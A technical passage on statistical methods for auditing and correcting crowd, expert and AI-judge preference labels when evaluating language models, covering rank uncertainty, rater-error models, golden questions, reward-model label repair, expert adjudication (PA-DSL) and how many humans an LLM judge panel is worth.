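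They also report a set of possible ranks for each model, as *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) did earlier. To find each set, they compute intervals for all the score differences at once, then count the models that are clearly better and clearly worse than the one being ranked. These sets can be very wide even when human votes are treated as the truth. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

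A new model may have crowd votes but no expert labels. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the equivalent problem for AI judges in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. They use older models to estimate how strongly a judge responds to true score differences and how it is biased by features such as length, and assume that both stay the same for the new model. They prove that collecting more comparisons from the judge can't remove the uncertainty in the older models' reference scores. If those scores came from a few hundred expert labels, even a million crowd votes on the new model would not remove that uncertainty.

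### What changes when many people vote

An AI judge applies the same prompt to every item, while each human rater has their own error rates. The mean expert-minus-crowd difference is therefore an average over raters, weighted by how many votes each one cast. For example, if the difference averages zero for the 30% of votes cast by users who know the subject and −12 points for the rest, the overall mean is −8.4 points. If knowledgeable users later cast half the votes, the mean becomes −6 points, even though no individual rater judges differently.

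Votes by the same person are also correlated, because a person who likes long answers will vote for them repeatedly. If each rater casts m votes and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the average vote grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 10,000 votes carry about as much information as 5,100 independent ones. This correlation hardly affects the corrected win rate, because the crowd's average has little sampling error anyway.

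Clustering matters much more if the auditor samples raters instead of votes. Suppose the auditor picks ten people and has experts check 20 votes by each. If the residuals of votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the margin widens from ±6.9 points to about ±11.7. Drawing 200 votes at random from the whole collection avoids this problem. If the auditor wants to generalise to future raters, the bootstrap should redraw whole raters with all their votes. Arena can only approximate this because it identifies voters by their internet address, which several people may share.

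Items may also receive different numbers of votes. If a platform requests extra votes whenever the first few conflict, difficult items get more votes and count too heavily in a pooled average. The auditor can instead average the votes on each item first and then give each item equal weight. The prediction f can depend on both the vote share and the number of votes, because a 2–0 result predicts an expert's verdict less reliably than a 20–0 result.

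Finally, a crowd's standards can drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose by 1.90 points a month within individual users' votes, so a change in who votes can't be the whole explanation. The stronger model's share of decisive votes, however, stayed flat in 2024.

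That drift can still change a win rate that counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose A gets 60% of votes, B gets 20%, and 20% call both bad. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is 70%. If the "both bad" share grows to 28%, taking votes from A and B in proportion, A's win rate falls to 68%, although A still wins three quarters of the decisive votes. An expert-minus-crowd difference measured in the earlier period would no longer correct the crowd's win rate accurately. Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed most of the drift in one model's verdicts with monthly adjustments estimated from other unchanged models.

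### More votes or more experts

A team with money left over could buy extra votes on each item instead of expert labels. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published what became the standard way to combine such votes, originally for medical assessments. It estimates each rater's error rates without any expert labels:

1. Start with the majority vote on each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate every rater's error rates by comparing their votes with it.
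3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to raters who appear accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose two raters who are right 90% of the time prefer A, and three who are right 60% of the time prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted, the odds in favour of A are 9²/1.5³, or 24 to 1, even though the majority chose B.

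Reclassification sampling uses a similar idea to estimate a total. Bekmetjev and colleagues have the same cheap rater classify some items twice and infer its accuracy from how often the two labels conflict. If a rater is right with probability q on every item, two independent labels conflict with probability 2q(1 − q). A conflict rate of 32% implies that q is 80%, which the team can use in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

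Reclassification sampling can be much cheaper than using experts. One comparison assumed that the rater's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80, the true rate was 40%, and an expert label cost 25 times as much as a vote. For the same budget, the best design using experts had a standard error 2.4 times as large as that of reclassification sampling. When the true rate was 1%, the design with experts did better.

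Two votes per item can't separate sensitivity from specificity, so Bekmetjev and colleagues have to assume a fixed ratio between them. In one simulation, they assumed the two were equal when sensitivity was actually 0.999 and specificity 0.80, and the method estimated a true rate of 40% as 52.6%. A third vote removes the need for this assumption. Both Dawid–Skene and reclassification sampling still assume that errors are independent, meaning that if one person misjudges an item, the next person is no more likely to misjudge it.

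Crowds often violate that assumption. Suppose each voter has a 90% chance of preferring A's answer on 60% of prompts and a 10% chance on the rest. With enough votes, Dawid–Skene will estimate that A is better on 60% of prompts and that voters are 90% accurate. Now suppose that on a quarter of the prompts where voters favor A, its answer contains a plausible falsehood that they overlook, so experts would prefer B. A is then better on only 45% of prompts, but the votes are the same as before, so collecting more of them can't distinguish the two cases. Comparing the crowd's verdicts with 200 expert labels would reveal a difference of about 15 points, with a margin of roughly ±5.

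Extra votes can make the label worse. If each voter has a 40% chance of noticing an error, a majority of three voters will notice it 35% of the time, and a majority of nine only 27%.

The same ambiguity arises in Bradley–Terry models that estimate how reliable each rater is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each score difference by a rater's trust value, which is negative for someone who consistently votes the wrong way. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether the majority or the minority is consistently wrong, so the method has to assume that most raters are reliable.

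Extra votes are more useful alongside an expert subsample, because they average out individual noise. If two votes on the same item have correlation r, averaging k votes multiplies ρ² by k/(1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.4, three votes per item raise the earlier ρ² of 0.17 to 0.28, and unlimited votes raise it to 0.43. For a margin of ±5 points with 2,000 items, going from one vote to three reduces the expert labels needed from about 279 to 245. At $5 per expert label, that saves about $170, so the 4,000 extra votes are worth buying only if they cost less than about four cents each.

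### Golden questions

Many crowdsourcing projects mix in golden questions, items with a known answer, to catch careless raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose them for preference labelling and how to tie bonuses to the results. They conclude that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. In experiments on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, such questions revealed more about raters' behaviour than the usual attention checks.

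In one model, a rater pays attention with probability a and otherwise picks at random. If attentive raters would prefer A 70% of the time and a is 0.8, A's observed win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. A team can use golden questions to estimate a and to find inattentive raters to remove or retrain.

Golden questions can't replace the validation subsample, because their answers are nearly certain, which makes them easier than average questions. A rater might get 95% of the golden questions right but only 75% of ordinary comparisons, where both answers sound plausible and one contains a subtle mistake. A correction based on the 95% would be much too small. If the team removes raters who fail the golden questions, it has to recompute both the crowd's average and the expert-minus-crowd difference from the remaining votes.

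### Repairing labels for a reward model

Developers also use preference labels to train reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Another model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. An audit's total is accurate as long as the label errors cancel out, but a reward model learns from individual labels, so correcting the average win rate doesn't fix its training data.

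The pseudo-outcomes that worked for regression coefficients can fail badly here, because a pair on which the expert reverses the crowd can get a label such as −49 or 50. A reward model with reward difference d between the two answers usually learns by minimising

−Y·log σ(d) − (1 − Y)·log(1 − σ(d))

If Y is −49, this loss falls without limit as d becomes more negative. A large neural network could therefore lower its training loss indefinitely by memorising a few expert-labelled pairs. A ranking of three models has too few scores to memorise anything, so the extreme values of Y average out.

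A safer approach is regression calibration, which trains the reward model on the predicted expert preference. In the earlier example, experts gave A an average of 0.68 when the user preferred A, 0.41 when the user called a tie and 0.26 when the user preferred B. Training on these numbers makes the reward model less confident, but it still favours A wherever the user did. The calibration can reverse a label only if it includes information that predicts users' mistakes, such as the length of the answers or whether they contain medical claims. With 200 expert labels, it can learn only a few such patterns.

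Several published methods change the training procedure without using expert labels. Hosseini and colleagues describe robust DPO, which adjusts direct preference optimisation (a way of training a language model on preferences without a separate reward model) on the assumption that labels flip at random. An expert subsample could supply the flip rate, but using a single rate treats a shared preference for confident falsehoods as random noise. Hosseini and colleagues also describe RE-PO and RGPO, which estimate annotators' reliability from the preference labels themselves, so, like Dawid–Skene, they have difficulty with errors that most people make.

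Filtering out disagreements also leaves in the errors on which all the annotators agree. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge most pairs and kept the three most similar judgements on each. They then dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and another 22% of samples that had no overall preference. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88, partly because they had removed the disagreements. Such filtering may be sensible for training, where ambiguous examples can do more harm than good, but in an audit it would change the set of examples that the win rate describes.

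A team that wants to repair training data has good reason to hand-pick pairs for the experts, because each corrected label is useful however the team found it. It could look for pairs on which the crowd and a strong AI judge disagree, or for topics on which users often miss mistakes. But to measure how often the resulting reward model agrees with experts, the team needs a separate random sample of pairs kept out of training.

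## When the experts disagree or err

Every correction so far has treated the expert label as the truth. That assumption can fail in three ways. A tired expert may fail an answer they would pass on another day. A whole group of experts may make the same mistake, for example if they all learned a dosing guideline that has since changed. And on some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, careful people disagree and no further evidence would settle the matter.

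Disagreement alone doesn't show which of these is happening. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them using the VariErr NLI dataset. For each of 500 sentence pairs, four annotators each decided whether one sentence followed from the other and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written which. The fitted model estimates that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own earlier labels, although with four annotators the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

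Acceptance varied about as much from judge to judge as from item to item, and some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning unusually often. If hard items had caused most of the disagreement, acceptance would have varied mainly by item. Chew and colleagues conclude that several coherent readings coexisted, so a single true label describes this task poorly. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because some judges may simply be stricter than others, four people are too few to measure such differences well, and, as the researchers note, two annotators can agree because they share a bad habit.

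### What expert errors do to the estimate

Write the expert label as Y = Y\* + e, where Y\* is the correct label and e is the expert's error. For ratings on a scale, e can average zero. The mean of n ratings is then still right on average, and its variance is

Var(Ȳ) = (σ² + τ²)/n

where σ² is the variance of the correct ratings and τ² is the variance of the errors. With σ² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and 200 ratings, the margin of error grows from ±0.139 to ±0.155. The auditor doesn't need to know τ², because the recorded ratings already vary more and the usual formula picks that up.

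Pass/fail labels are different because their errors on any single item can't average zero. If the correct label is 1, the only possible error is −1. Suppose experts wrongly fail a fraction a of good answers and wrongly pass a fraction b of bad ones. If the true pass rate is θ, the bias in the experts' pass rate is b(1 − θ) − aθ, the same formula as for the judge's raw pass rate. If both error rates are 5% and the true pass rate is 90%, the experts pass 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86% of answers.

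| True pass rate | Expected expert pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 59.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% |
| 99% | 94.1% |

The last row matters most for safety audits, where a true failure rate of 1% would look like 5.9%.

Collecting more expert labels makes the interval less likely to contain the true value of 90%, because it narrows around the biased value of 86%. With about 290 labels, the margin of error equals the four-point bias, and a 95% interval contains the true value only about half the time. With 1,000 labels, it does so about 5% of the time.

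The judge can't help either. The design-based estimate adds the mean residual to the judge's mean, so on average it is

E[Ŷ] + E[Y − Ŷ] = E[Y] = θ + E[e]

The correction removes the judge's errors but not the experts'. A perfect judge would pass exactly 90% of the answers, yet it would appear four points too lenient, and the auditor would wrongly lower its figure to 86%.

The auditor's options depend on the cause of the errors. If each expert errs independently on 5% of answers, a majority vote of three experts is wrong on only 0.7%, and the estimate rises to 89.4%. But if the errors come from an outdated guideline that all the experts follow, the majority makes the same errors and the estimate stays at 86%.

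*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses several possibly incorrect human labels per item to correct for random coding mistakes. The method relies on assumptions about the labels that random sampling doesn't guarantee, and the paper gives researchers ways to check them. If all the experts make the same mistake, an auditor needs a more accurate source than their labels to correct it.

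### Adding a third level of labels

Many teams already have such a standard for a few items, because a senior reviewer or panel settles difficult cases. This is called adjudication. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, combine these adjudicated labels with ordinary expert labels and judge labels. Their July 2026 method, partially adjudicated design-based supervised learning (PA-DSL), applies the DSL correction twice. With the simplest possible predictions, it works like this:

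1. The judge labels all 10,000 answers and passes 66%.
2. The auditor draws 1,000 answers at random, so π = 0.1, and two ordinary experts label each one. They agree on 800 and disagree on 200.
3. A senior panel adjudicates a random 120 of the 200 disputed answers and a random 80 of the 800 agreed ones. The chance of adjudication, φ, is therefore 0.6 for disputed answers and 0.1 for agreed ones.
4. The auditor compares the panel with the first expert. Suppose the panel passes 12 more of the disputed answers than that expert did, and one more of the agreed ones. Dividing by φ gives 12/0.6 + 1/0.1 = 30 of the 1,000 answers, so the first expert's pass rate is three points too low.
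5. The auditor compares the first expert with the judge on the same 1,000 answers. Suppose the expert passed six points fewer. The estimate is 66 − 6 + 3 = 63%.

Every answer the experts review needs a known, nonzero chance of being sent to the adjudication panel, just as every answer needs such a chance of being sent to the experts. If the panel had read only disputed answers, the estimate would have been 62%.

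The full method replaces the judge's label with a fitted prediction gᵢ, based on the judge label and other known facts about the answer. It replaces the first expert's label with a better prediction mᵢ, which also uses the ordinary expert labels. Both come from cross-fitting and both predict the panel's label, Aᵢ. The pseudo-outcome for each answer is

Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(mᵢ − gᵢ) + (RᵢVᵢ/πᵢφᵢ)(Aᵢ − mᵢ)

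where Rᵢ is 1 if ordinary experts labelled the answer and Vᵢ is 1 if the panel also did. Both predictions cancel on average, for the same reason as in the basic design-based estimator, and only the average of Aᵢ is left. The ordinary experts can be biased or make the same mistakes as each other without biasing the result.

Their labels still reduce the variance, which for constant π and φ is

Var(θ̂) ≈ (1/N)·[ Var(g) + E(m − g)²/π + E(A − m)²/(πφ) ]

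The ordinary labels let the auditor divide the part of the judge's error that the ordinary experts predict by π. Without those labels, the auditor would have to divide all of the error by πφ, which is very small. Suppose the panel adjudicates a random 200 of the 1,000 answers, and the judge predicts the panel's labels as well as the running example's judge predicted expert labels. The judge and panel alone give a margin of ±5.4 points. If the ordinary labels explain two thirds of what the judge leaves unexplained, the margin falls to ±3.7 points.

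### How the method performed

Chew and Williams simulated audits of 50,000 items. Two ordinary reviewers read 10% of the items, and a panel then adjudicated a quarter of those, or a tenth in the hardest setting. The true pass rate was about 43%. The table compares PA-DSL with two simpler methods. One treats the ordinary reviewers' majority verdict as the truth, and the other uses only the adjudicated labels to correct the judge. Errors are in percentage points.

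| Setting | Typical error, majority verdict | Coverage, majority verdict | Typical error, adjudicated only | Typical error, PA-DSL | Coverage, PA-DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, careful reviewers | 0.9 | 82% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 95% |
| Average judge and reviewers | 1.6 | 57% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 95% |
| Weak judge, unreliable reviewers | 2.3 | 43% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 94% |

In the two harder settings, the majority verdict had the smallest typical error, even though its intervals were badly wrong. The pass rate was near one half, so wrong passes and wrong failures roughly cancelled on average. They did not cancel within each simulated audit, probably because each audit drew a new set of reviewers with its own leanings, and the intervals did not account for this variation. With a pass rate of 90%, the errors would not cancel even on average.

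When the true regression slope was 1, estimates from the majority verdict were off by at least 0.4 in every setting, and their confidence intervals never contained the true value. PA-DSL's intervals had about the right coverage. Its typical error was 17% and 10% lower than with adjudicated labels alone in the two easier settings, but only 1% lower in the hardest, because there the reviewers' labels added almost nothing to the prediction of the panel's verdict.

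One shortcut is to train a model to predict the panel's label and use its predictions for every reviewed item, without the final correction. This gave slopes close to the truth, but the coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 65%, 26% and 7% in the three settings because the intervals ignored the uncertainty in the model itself.

The researchers also tested the method on about 116,000 Wikipedia discussion comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks. They estimated how attacks related to whether the writer was logged in. PA-DSL's typical error was 15% lower than with adjudicated labels alone, and its coverage was 97.5%. But the "adjudicated" label was a consensus computed from a separate group of crowd workers, so the test shows that the correction works on real disagreements, but not how well real panels adjudicate.

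PA-DSL treats the panel's labels as correct, rather than those of ordinary experts, so mistakes that the panel's members share bias the result. When the simulated panel made errors on 5% of items, more often on some kinds of item than others, the estimated slope fell from about 1.01 to 0.87 and coverage fell to 78%.

For planning, Chew and Williams suggest that ordinary reviewers read 10 to 20% of items and that a panel adjudicates 10 to 25% of those, mostly the disputed ones. These ranges come from simulations with one set of error rates, so a pilot is a better way to judge whether ordinary labels predict the panel's verdicts well enough to be worth buying.

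### A second opinion or a new item

An auditor who can pay for 900 readings could have experts read 900 answers once or 300 answers three times. Reading 900 answers once gives a more precise estimate of the average rating if the experts' errors average zero. With a budget of B readings and k experts per answer, the variance of the estimate is (kσ² + τ²)/B, where σ² is the variance between answers and τ² is the variance of the experts' errors. This is lowest at k = 1. Having a second expert read the same answer reduces only the expert error, while reading a new answer also reduces the sampling error.

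That assumes new items are free. If each item costs c_item to produce and each reading costs c_expert, the best number of readings per item is about

k = √[ τ²·c_item / (σ²·c_expert) ]

For example, if a long run of an AI agent costs $80, having an expert read it costs $5, and τ² is a quarter of σ², two experts should read each run.

Labelling new items is also better than relabelling the same ones when the goal is to find the more accurate of two systems that sort items into two classes, such as two AI judges. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of choosing correctly. If each label is right 80% of the time, label errors shrink the measured gap between the two judges to 0.6 of its true size. A majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured gap to 0.79 of its true size,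 an increase by a factor of 1.32. Spending the same money on three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the sampling error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The proof covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion smaller cases found no exception.

The result can fail if the label errors favour the worse judge. Dorner and Hardt also list an exception for cases where the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking. A pass rate is such a case. If the true rate is 90% and each reading has an independent 5% chance of error, single readings of 900 answers give an estimate with a typical error of 4.2 points, nearly all of it bias. Majority verdicts on 300 answers, with three readings each, have a typical error of 1.9 points. If the experts share the same mistake, though, extra readings don't help, and the money should go to a better standard.

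Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, to find unclear instructions before the main round of labelling.

### Questions with no single right answer

When experts disagree for good reasons, the auditor has to decide what the total should measure. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would approve each answer in a collection. The average approval rate is 60%, but a majority would approve 100% of the answers. Both are legitimate targets, and they can lead to opposite decisions about releasing a product.

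The choice also determines whether single labels are biased. If the auditor assigns a randomly chosen expert to each answer, that expert's label is right on average for the first target, because the expert passes the answer with exactly the probability that the auditor wants to average. For the second target, the same label is an error-prone measurement. In the Wikipedia test, when Chew and Williams defined an attack by majority vote, using one worker's label per comment gave a slope that was off by 0.41 and intervals that never contained the target. When they instead used the share of workers who saw an attack, the same labels gave a slope that was off by only 0.01 and intervals that contained the target 98% of the time, so adjudication was unnecessary.

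Some audits need the whole distribution of answers for each item, for example to find the replies that divide experts most. That takes many labels per item, which a team might hope to get from a panel of AI judges. In September 2026, Li, Yu and Li tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* with 32 models from ten companies. The models answered 1,000 questions in each of three language-inference tasks, and each question already had answers from 100 people.

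The study measured the squared distance between the judges' and people's distributions on each item, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. If people split 60/30/10 over three answers and all the judges choose the first, the squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The average squared distance would be 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54 for one random person and 0.54/m for m people. On this item, the whole panel therefore comes as close as 0.54/0.26, or about two, people.

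| Task | People the 32 judges were worth | Projected limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SNLI | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| αNLI | 3.4 | 3.7 |

On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges was worth only 1.5 people. Adding judges helps little because they tend to make the same errors. Choosing them well helps more. On MNLI, Li and colleagues took the five most accurate judges and replaced two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. The resulting panel was worth about 2.5 people, slightly more than all 32 judges together. They measured that gain on the same items they used to choose the panel, so it would probably be smaller on new ones.

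Three people per item would also be much better than these judges for estimating a total, because people's individual differences average out over 1,000 items, while a bias the judges share does not. The study's figures imply that the judges' overall distribution on MNLI was off by the equivalent of moving about 10% of all answers from one category to another, compared with only about 0.5% on αNLI. An auditor can remove that bias with the usual correction, using one randomly chosen expert per sampled item and treating the judges' shares as the prediction.

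Checking a panel's distribution on individual items takes far more expert labels. With only five experts per item, the share of experts choosing each label is noisy, so even a panel that matched the underlying distribution perfectly would appear as far off as five random people.
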